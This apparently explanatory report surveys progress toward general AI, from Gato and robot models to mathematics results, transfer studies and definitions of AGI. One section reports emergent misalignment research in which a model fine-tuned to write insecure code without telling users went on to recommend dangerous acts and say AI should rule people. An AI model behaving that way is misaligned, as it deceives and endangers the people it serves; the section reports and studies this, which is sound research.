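To play a game, Gato receives the current picture and produces the tokens for an action. Software converts these into a button press, the game returns a new picture, and the cycle repeats. Different tasks can look alike. The same robot arm, for example, may have to stack a block or push it aside. Gato therefore usually starts from a recorded demonstration that identifies the task, just as the target-language token identifies the language in Google's translator.

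### What Gato could do

Gato has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 604 tasks. About 85% of its training samples came from games, simulated robots and other control tasks. For the simulated tasks, DeepMind trained specialist programs by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and training reinforces those that earn a reward. Gato then learned to imitate the specialists rather than learning the games by trial and error.

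The researchers scored Gato on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the specialist's level. It scored above 50 on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. No single set of parameters had done this across so many tasks before, but half of a specialist's score is a modest standard. Gato matched or beat the average human in 23 of 51 Atari games. A version of the same size trained only on Atari did so in 44, and in the other seven the specialists it imitated also scored below the human average.

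This looks like the interference in multilingual translators. Reed and colleagues expected a larger model to do better, and said they had kept Gato small so that it could control a real robot without delay. Atari also made up only about a fifth of Gato's training samples, so part of the gap may come from less training on those games.

To test whether skills carried over to new tasks, the researchers kept four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a few demonstrations of each. They compared it with versions trained on less varied data and with one that had no earlier training.

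| New task | Earlier training on everything else | Earlier training on text and images only |
|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Best result | No benefit |
| Simulated robot assembly | Best result, by a smaller margin | Harmful |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Helpful, but no more than training on that 3D world alone | Helpful |
| Boxing on Atari | Worse than no earlier training | Worse than no earlier training |

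The researchers suggest that photographs helped with the apple task because its 3D world looks fairly natural, and that nothing helped with boxing because its images are unlike anything else in the data. Transfer thus depended on how much the new task resembled an old one.

Gato's best result came from stacking blocks. It had learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, and after fine-tuning that included 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, it succeeded at the new task 60% of the time on a real robot. A network without earlier training succeeded once in 200 attempts. The gain is large, but the new task used the same arm and nearly the same movements. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from its shared framework.

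DeepMind then applied the same training procedure to robot arms alone. *RoboCat* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 240 tasks and learned 13 more by fine-tuning, with 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each new real-world task. Once fine-tuned on a task, RoboCat could practise it to generate training data for the next version.

### Robots built on language models

Gato started from random parameters and saw relatively little text. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) instead started with large models that had already learned from images and text on the web, and taught them to output robot movements. This approach is appealing because web data is much more plentiful than robot data. The robot demonstrations came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months, very little compared with the billions of images and tokens that such models learn from.

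RT-2 represents a movement as eight whole numbers. One indicates whether the task is finished, six give the change in the hand's position and rotation, and one gives how far the gripper is open. Each number except the first has 256 possible values. If the range for sideways movement were 10 centimetres in each direction, a move of 5 centimetres to the right would be written as 192. The model receives a camera image with a question about what the robot should do, and outputs the numbers as though they were words in another language.

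The researchers kept mixing web data into the robot training, because a model trained on robot data alone coped less well with new situations. Whenever the model was controlling a robot, they also blocked every token except those for valid movements, because a robot can't execute a word. In Google's translator, words in the wrong language were improbable but still possible.

In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 handled unfamiliar objects much better than earlier robot models and followed some instructions that had no counterpart in the robot data. Asked for something to use as an improvised hammer, it picked a rock. It had learned from the web what a hammer is for, and from the robot data how to pick things up. Its knowledge of objects and words carried over to controlling robots, but Brohan and colleagues say that its physical skills remained limited to those in the robot data. The largest version,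 with 55 billion parameters, could choose only one to three movements per second.

A later model extended the approach beyond robot arms. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent that began as a language model with image input and learned to move objects, navigate, play video games and operate software on a screen. In one simulated test of picking up objects, it succeeded 83% of the time in scenes it had not seen, beating a specialist system with direct access to the simulator's data.

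By July 2026, Google DeepMind's robot models could control a whole humanoid, including its legs and fingers. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the smallest model in the family can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. This suggests that skills carry over from one robot body to another, although the announcement does not compare the model with one trained from scratch. The system uses two models, one that plans and talks to people and one that moves the robot, so its breadth does not come from a single set of parameters.

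Its success rates varied widely with the task. According to DeepMind figures in Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, a humanoid succeeded 92% of the time at unscrewing a light bulb, 40% at closing a zip-lock bag, and 36% at screwing in a bulb. A robot with simple two-fingered grippers succeeded 89.6% of the time at precise insertion.

The next version came in November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the task, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). Even if the rate for screwing in a light bulb had doubled, the robot would still fail more than one time in four. At two Mercedes-Benz plants, humanoids sorted metal brackets into trays with 96% success. The head of the robot's manufacturer said the models had improved greatly over a few weeks of extra training,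 so the 96% rate is for a model adapted to one job. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and a broad range of tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*.

### Video models as problem solvers

GPT-2 learned some translation because it had to predict text that contained translations. Models that generate video may pick up visual skills in a similar way. In *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Veo 3 an image and a written instruction, and treated the video it generated as its answer. For a maze, the instruction was to move a marker to the goal without crossing a wall. The researchers tried 62 kinds of task, including outlining objects, editing pictures and showing how to use a tool.

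Given ten attempts at each small maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes at least once, while its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%. Veo 3 still generally performed worse than systems built for a single visual task, as GPT-3 had in translation. Nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks, but its training videos may well include people solving mazes or tracing outlines, just as PaLM's training text included accidental translations. The language model that rewrites Veo's instructions could also be doing some of the reasoning, although the researchers found that a language model given the image could not reliably solve several of the key tasks alone.

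### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, AI moved from specialized to general systems within a few years. In 2024, two DeepMind programs built for mathematics together reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One of them, AlphaProof, learned by a method based on AlphaZero's. People had to translate the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof.

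In 2025, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for gold. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. Both were general language models, but Google's was more specialized. Google had trained it further on mathematical reasoning and given it good solutions to other problems and some tips on Olympiad questions. OpenAI said its model had no training specific to the Olympiad.

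Research is harder than a contest because no one knows beforehand whether a solution exists. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one line. These zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude didn't find a proof, but it raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) quotes the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who thought this showed that AI could do interesting research and not only solve the problems people set for it.

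Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with computer checks. Alpöge said that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that Claude made rapid progress near the end. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that the announcement did not say which version of Claude he used. Although Claude is a general-purpose model, it is therefore unclear how far Anthropic had adapted this version to mathematics. The proof also came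 from a model working with an expert, who had wanted to prove the hypothesis since his student days.

### Coverage and transfer

A model trained on mathematics, programming and chemistry may do well in all three simply because its training covered all three. To show transfer from one domain to another, researchers have to take models that differ only in whether they trained on the first domain and compare them on the second. Nobody retrains the largest commercial models without mathematics to see what else gets worse, so most of the evidence comes from smaller models.

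Computer code was an early candidate for a skill that carries over, because programs are strict, step-by-step text and many developers suspected that they teach a model to reason. In *To Code, or Not To Code?*, Aryabumi and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters with and without code at different stages of training. Adding code raised scores by up to 8.2% on reasoning in ordinary language and up to 4.2% on general knowledge. These are relative gains from the best training recipe, so a score of 50 on the reasoning tests would become about 54. Code seems to help a little with other tasks.

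Mathematics has since become the standard test case. Developers train models heavily on it because software can check numerical answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 openly available reasoning models and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other domains. The training method was the best predictor of which models had improved elsewhere.

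To isolate the method, they trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in two ways on the same mathematics problems. In supervised fine-tuning, a larger model writes out solutions, the researchers keep those with the right answer, and the smaller model learns to reproduce them token by token. In reinforcement learning, the smaller model writes its own solutions and receives only a reward for a correct final answer. The method they used, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem:

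advantage of an attempt = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and each correct attempt earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Because the model learns from text it already tends to write, it changes less than when it copies another model. The table gives the percentages of correct answers.

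| Test | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting made-up statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

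Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning taught mathematics about equally well. But fine-tuning badly damaged the model's ability to follow instructions, while reinforcement learning improved every score in the table. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) likewise found that reinforcement learning on mathematics kept a more even mix of skills than fine-tuning did, though the paper found only limited gains outside mathematics.

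### The same training, different results

A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model and on Google's Gemma-3-12B, using 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. The table compares the score changes in percentage points.

| Test | Qwen, Huan and colleagues | Qwen, Cheng and colleagues | Gemma, Cheng and colleagues |
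|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | +27.4 | +11.9 | +2.0 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | +15.1 | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | +10.9 | +5.9 | +0.3 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | +54.7 | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +0.8 | −6.6 | −1.2 |
| Spotting made-up statements (HaluEval) | +5.0 | −6.7 | −1.0 |

For Qwen, the gains in science, programming and planning held up, but the small gains on the last two tests became losses. Gemma gained almost nothing on these tests outside mathematics, but it improved a lot on some others. Its score for answering questions in a conversation about a text rose from 52.3 to 78.6, and Qwen also improved on that test. At using software tools, Gemma rose from 43.3 to 52.6 while Qwen fell from 30.9 to 22.7. The same problems can therefore help one model and harm another, and which one benefits depends on the test.

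Some of the gains also probably come from better answer formatting rather than better skills. On the planning test, the same untrained Qwen model scored 10.7 in the first study and 54.3 in the second, while the trained models scored almost the same, 65.4 and 66.1. The untrained model probably scored so low in the first study because it often failed to give its answer in the required form, and training fixed that. Training can also make formatting worse. In the second study, both Qwen and Gemma scored 0.0 on spotting made-up statements after fine-tuning. Guessing would do better, so these models probably stopped giving usable answers.

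Cheng and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning mostly changes which of a model's existing strategies it uses. They sampled 16 answers to each of 240 questions before and after training, and had a language model sort them by method. The average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used binary search eight times, a slower comparison of all pairs six times and a third method twice. After training, it used binary search all 16 times. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16, so training did not only narrow the range of methods.

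From a simplified mathematical model, they derive what this means for a new task. Let S be the strategies that training on similar problems favours most, V the strategies that work on the new task, and P₀ the original model's probabilities on that task. After long training,

P(a working strategy) = P₀(S and V) / P₀(S)

Suppose the original model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only B works on the new task, so the model chooses correctly 30% of the time. If training leaves only B and C, that chance rises to 30/50, or 60%. If it leaves only A and C, the chance falls to zero. The same kind of training can therefore produce transfer or forgetting, depending on whether the same strategies work in both domains. Fine-tuning on solutions is riskier under this account because it reinforces only the strategies that were demonstrated, while reinforcement learning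 keeps all those that worked in training. The derivation assumes that training adds no new strategies, and the 12.7% may indicate that this assumption is too strict.

A second measurement partly supports the idea. On problems from a hard American mathematics contest in 2024, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's success on a single attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%. With 1,024 attempts per problem, though, the original model solved 90% of the problems at least once, and the trained model solved 83%. Training made good solutions more frequent without widening the range of problems the model could solve. But on a puzzle task that the original model almost never got right, training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

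### What carries over

If reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities a model already has, it should help most in domains its earlier training covered well. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found this pattern across six domains. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science, which are common in training text, even when the reinforcement learning used problems from other domains. They improved at logic, simulation and questions about tables mainly when trained on problems of the same kind.

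*When Domains Interact* (2026) found much the same with a smaller Qwen model and four domains. Training on any one of them raised the model's mathematics score by about 20 percentage points. Science scores improved somewhat with training on other domains, while logic and puzzle scores barely improved without training on their own data. Little mathematics can be learned from puzzles, so the 20 points probably came mostly from better use of what the model already knew. This is transfer by the usual test, since training on puzzles improved mathematics, but it relies on broad coverage in earlier training.

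A domain's name can also be a poor guide to what carries over. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, 2026) separated the topic of a problem from the method of solving it. Double counting, for instance, proves that two quantities are equal by counting the same things in two ways. To prepare a model for probability problems that need double counting, a developer could use other probability problems or combinatorics problems solved by double counting. In all 40 comparisons, across five models, examples with the same method helped more than examples on the same topic. The finding fits the idea that strategies transfer, though it covers only a few methods within mathematics.

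Apparent transfer between domains sometimes comes from a teacher model. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a form of training in which a small model writes answers and a stronger model corrects its probabilities token by token. Training on programming or science questions improved the small model's mathematics, and even general instructions could do so. But switching to a teacher of different origin changed the results more than switching the subject of the questions. The teacher's corrections evidently passed on its mathematical ability, whatever the questions were about.

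### When bad behaviour spreads

Training on one task can also change how a model behaves elsewhere, not just how well it performs. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as those that recommended something dangerous or said AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

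Their controls help explain the result. A model fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way, so fine-tuning on code was not the cause. Nor did a model trained on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had asked for it for a security class, which made the code an honest answer. The misaligned model had apparently learned something closer to a willingness to harm the user than a habit of writing bad code. It also differed from a model trained to comply with harmful requests, since it often refused such requests but volunteered harmful answers to innocent questions.

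Other researchers have since reproduced the effect in different model families and sizes, and with very small changes to the parameters, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). They disagree about its cause. One explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to write as many kinds of character, and that training on harmful examples shifts them towards a malicious one. To test this, researchers compared a model's internal vectors when it was told to be evil with those when it was told to be kind. The difference gives a direction in the vector space, and narrow fine-tuning moved models along that direction.

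*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that this explanation treats the model too much like a person. It proposes studying the effect as ordinary generalization from data, by measuring how similarly the original model represents the training examples and the test questions. If the representations are similar, training on the examples should also change the model's answers to the test questions, and the spread is no longer surprising.

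*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for a version of this. The researchers could partly predict how misaligned a model's answer to a question would be after fine-tuning from its internal vectors for that question beforehand. Fine-tuning also shifted the vectors for training examples and for unrelated questions in similar directions. The researchers varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well without the broader harm, but found no clear case. The two explanations are compatible, since the direction that the questions share could be a shift towards a malicious character.

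Misalignment from fine-tuning is hard to measure because a fine-tuned model may give bad answers because it has become incoherent, or may have already given them before fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures the change from the original model on eight kinds of misbehaviour, and pairs each harmful training set with a harmless one of matching form. It also tracks whether the model has become less capable or coherent, or refuses more often. Such comparisons are needed because different narrow training sets can produce different kinds of misalignment, and most proposed explanations come from separate experiments and cannot be tested against one another.

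## 2007 to 2026: how generality is defined and measured

The number of tasks a system can do is a poor measure of how general it is, because people decide where one task ends and another begins. M2M-100's 9,900 translation directions could count as 9,900 tasks or as one. *AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which researchers infer from performance on many tasks. Anyone who defines general intelligence has to choose which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

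### Every environment a computer can produce

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the broadest choice in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any system that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a game. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could produce.
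- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simpler environments more weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program about a millionth. Legg and Hutter justify this with Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights. Under these weights, skill at translation barely affects the score, because a program that simulates a Portuguese speaker who needs a translator would be very long. The same is true of most of what people use AI for.

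Nobody can compute the universal intelligence score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a practical version that tests learning programs in randomly generated environments.

### Learning new skills efficiently

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because developers can buy skill with enough data. Chollet's definition is instead about how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In outline, it is the average over a set of tasks of

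generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, experience is the data it learns from, and generalization difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that experience. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at a new card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. The first is more intelligent. AlphaZero was highly skilled but not efficient in this sense, because it needed hundreds of millions of positions to overtake Elmo at shogi.

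*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether it covers everything people mean by the word. The definition is also hard to apply to a language model, because the model's training text may have contained problems much like those used to test it.

To reduce this difficulty, Chollet designed ARC, a test made up of puzzles that require little prior knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The latest version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the solver in unfamiliar interactive environments and counts the actions it takes to solve them. To beat the test, an AI system must solve private environments it has not seen before in no more actions, on average,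 than people need.

This measure leaves out how much computing each action takes, which can vary greatly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey published in March 2026, found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. It also found that the methods then available did not carry over reliably from one version of the test to the next.

### Depth and breadth

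*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates performance separately from breadth. Its framework for artificial general intelligence (AGI) has five levels above "no AI".

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | About that of an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
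| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

A system at any level can be narrow or general. "General" means it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that plays Go, is a narrow system at the "virtuoso" level, while the general models of around 2024 reached only the "emerging" level, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). The framework grades autonomy separately, so a model that only answers questions can reach the same level as one that works alone for days.

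Dividing AI systems into narrow and general is crude. Google's 2016 translator and Gato both did more than one task, but neither came close to doing most tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized this division and proposed five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds just one category, "broad", between narrow and general.

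The percentiles also depend on who the model is compared with. A translation model might be better than 90% of bilingual adults but only half of professional translators, which would make it expert by the first comparison and competent by the second. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, concludes that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail, and notes that the choice of tests remains tied to the company that wrote the framework. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a later framework that builds on the levels, argues that existing measures don't cover the full range of human cognition or compare AI with people reliably enough.

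### Ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their categories of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by looking for patterns in more than a century of human test results. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they left out six physical or sensory abilities and drew ten categories from the rest. Each category is worth 10 points, so a score of 100 means AGI.

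| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list and reverse it | 2 | 4 |
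| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a text quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It gained nothing in storing new memories, because neither model could retain what it learned between conversations.

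The totals depend on some debatable choices. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to emphasize breadth, so reaction time and copying speed count as much as reasoning. The scale also stops at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that solves open research problems could not score higher there. The categories are based on how human abilities vary, and a machine's abilities may divide up differently.

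### Four verdicts on one system

A model could do almost all office work, including translation, better than 90% of the professionals who do it, and still be unable to retain anything from one conversation to the next. It could also need thousands of attempts to learn an unfamiliar game that people pick up in minutes.

| Definition | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Probably low, because simple, unfamiliar environments dominate the sum and the model learns those slowly |
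| Chollet | Low, because its skills required an enormous amount of experience |
| *Levels of AGI* | Expert at most tasks, but arguably not general, because it is bad at learning new skills |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | About 89, if it loses the ten points for storing memories and the one for adapting to feedback |

Two people could agree on everything this model can and cannot do and still disagree about whether it is close to AGI. Their answers depend largely on whether they judge a trained model by what it can already do or by how quickly it learns something new.

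### The common factor

All this testing would be less necessary if a model's score in one area predicted its scores in the others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists attribute this pattern to a common factor called g. Ilić and Gignac (2024) found the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Larger models tended to score higher on the common factor, though with diminishing returns.

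Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured how much of the variation a few factors explain. They collected the scores of 77 models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability, and applied principal component analysis:

1. Put the scores in a table, with one row for each model and one column for each test.
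2. Find the weighted combination of tests that varies most from model to model. This is the first component.
3. Find the combination that captures most of the remaining variation, and repeat.

If three models scored 20, 40 and 60 on one test and 30, 50 and 70 on another, the first component would explain all the variation, because each model's second score is exactly 10 points above its first. In the real data, the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component was roughly an average of all the tests, the second emphasized mathematics and programming, and the third emphasized mainly programming.

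Other researchers found similar patterns. Ruan and colleagues report that Ilić had earlier found one factor that explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards, and that Burnell and colleagues found three that explained 82% of the variation on another collection of tests. These percentages depend on which models are included. If a sample has many very weak models and a few very strong ones, most tests will rank them the same way and the common factor will look larger.

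### One ability or more training?

A common factor can reflect something other than a single underlying ability. Among children aged four to twelve, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, language models' scores on different tasks could rise together because they all increase with the amount of training.

Ruan and colleagues estimated the computation that went into training each model as

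C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens needs about 8.4 × 10²² operations. They found that, within a family of models that share a training recipe, the score S on the first component follows

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

where θ and ν are constants for that family. Each tenfold increase in computation therefore adds about the same amount to the score. The fit was close, with computation explaining more than 90% of the variation within a family.

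When developers make a model larger and train it on more text, they usually add text on every subject, including mathematics, French and chemistry. Scores in all three would then rise together even if the network handled each subject separately. The common factor describes differences between models and does not predict how one model's other abilities change when it specializes. For example, the model that Huan and colleagues fine-tuned on mathematics got worse at following instructions.

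### A single scale for models

The research group Epoch AI uses the tendency of scores to rise together to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method, item response theory, comes from educational testing. In its basic form, it assumes that model m's score on benchmark b is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

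Because this links every model to every benchmark, developers can estimate a model's capability from whichever tests it has taken, as *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. They can also compare models from different years, even though older tests have become too easy. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the index in November 2025, with a likely range of about 152 to 158. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top score began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning.

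The index is designed to give each model a single number, so it is not evidence that models have only one underlying ability. A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in vision can get the same score as one with the opposite profile. Points also don't translate directly into usefulness, since a five-point gain might make no difference to one job but make another possible for the first time.

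### Whole jobs

Most benchmarks consist of short, separate problems, while jobs involve many steps that depend on one another. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to complete. The score is the percentage of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

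This remarkable rise could come from a much smaller improvement at each step of a project, so it doesn't mean that agents became 16 times as capable. If a project has ten steps that must all go right, raising the success rate per step from 70% to 92% raises the share of completed projects from about 3% to 43%. Completed projects are what matter to a client. The average also doesn't show how broad the success is, because a score of 41% could mean moderate success in every field or nearly complete success in some and failure in others. The index covers only work that people can do remotely.

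### Definitions for the law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. To help companies apply this definition to their own models, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a rough threshold. A model generally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

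A model that uses 3 billion parameters for each token passes 10²³ operations after about 5.6 trillion training tokens, according to Ruan and colleagues' formula. A dedicated translation model that started as a general language model could therefore exceed the threshold. But the threshold is only an indication, and under the guidelines a model that exceeds it but can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, is not general-purpose.

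Computation is easier to count than abilities, but it measures them only indirectly. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) warn that thresholds based on a model's characteristics can quickly become outdated. A system's abilities also increasingly depend on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead. Figures from Anthropic support their concern. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ training operations, but most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less, and many used far less, according to the Chinese news site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

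### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed a different measure in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not train on. Its logarithm, which is also the training loss of a language model, is

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(s_i | s₁, …, s_i₋₁)

where s₁ to s_n are the tokens of the test text. Lower is better. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2 and its log-perplexity, in natural logarithms, is 0.69.

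OpenAI measures perplexity on code from its own internal software. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When the company upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76, it began to produce major results on open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they reach specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date.

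The measure does not depend on a list of tasks, so a developer can track it before anyone knows what a model will be able to do, and it stays useful when a particular exam becomes too easy. But Pachocki acknowledges that it corresponds to no task anyone cares about, and that its lowest possible value is unknown because no model can predict text perfectly. Companies also use different test data, which makes their results hard to compare.

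Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 180, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 240. Their log-perplexities, which are the loss per token, are then 0.90 and 0.75. A limit on log-perplexity would have to correct for this, for example by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

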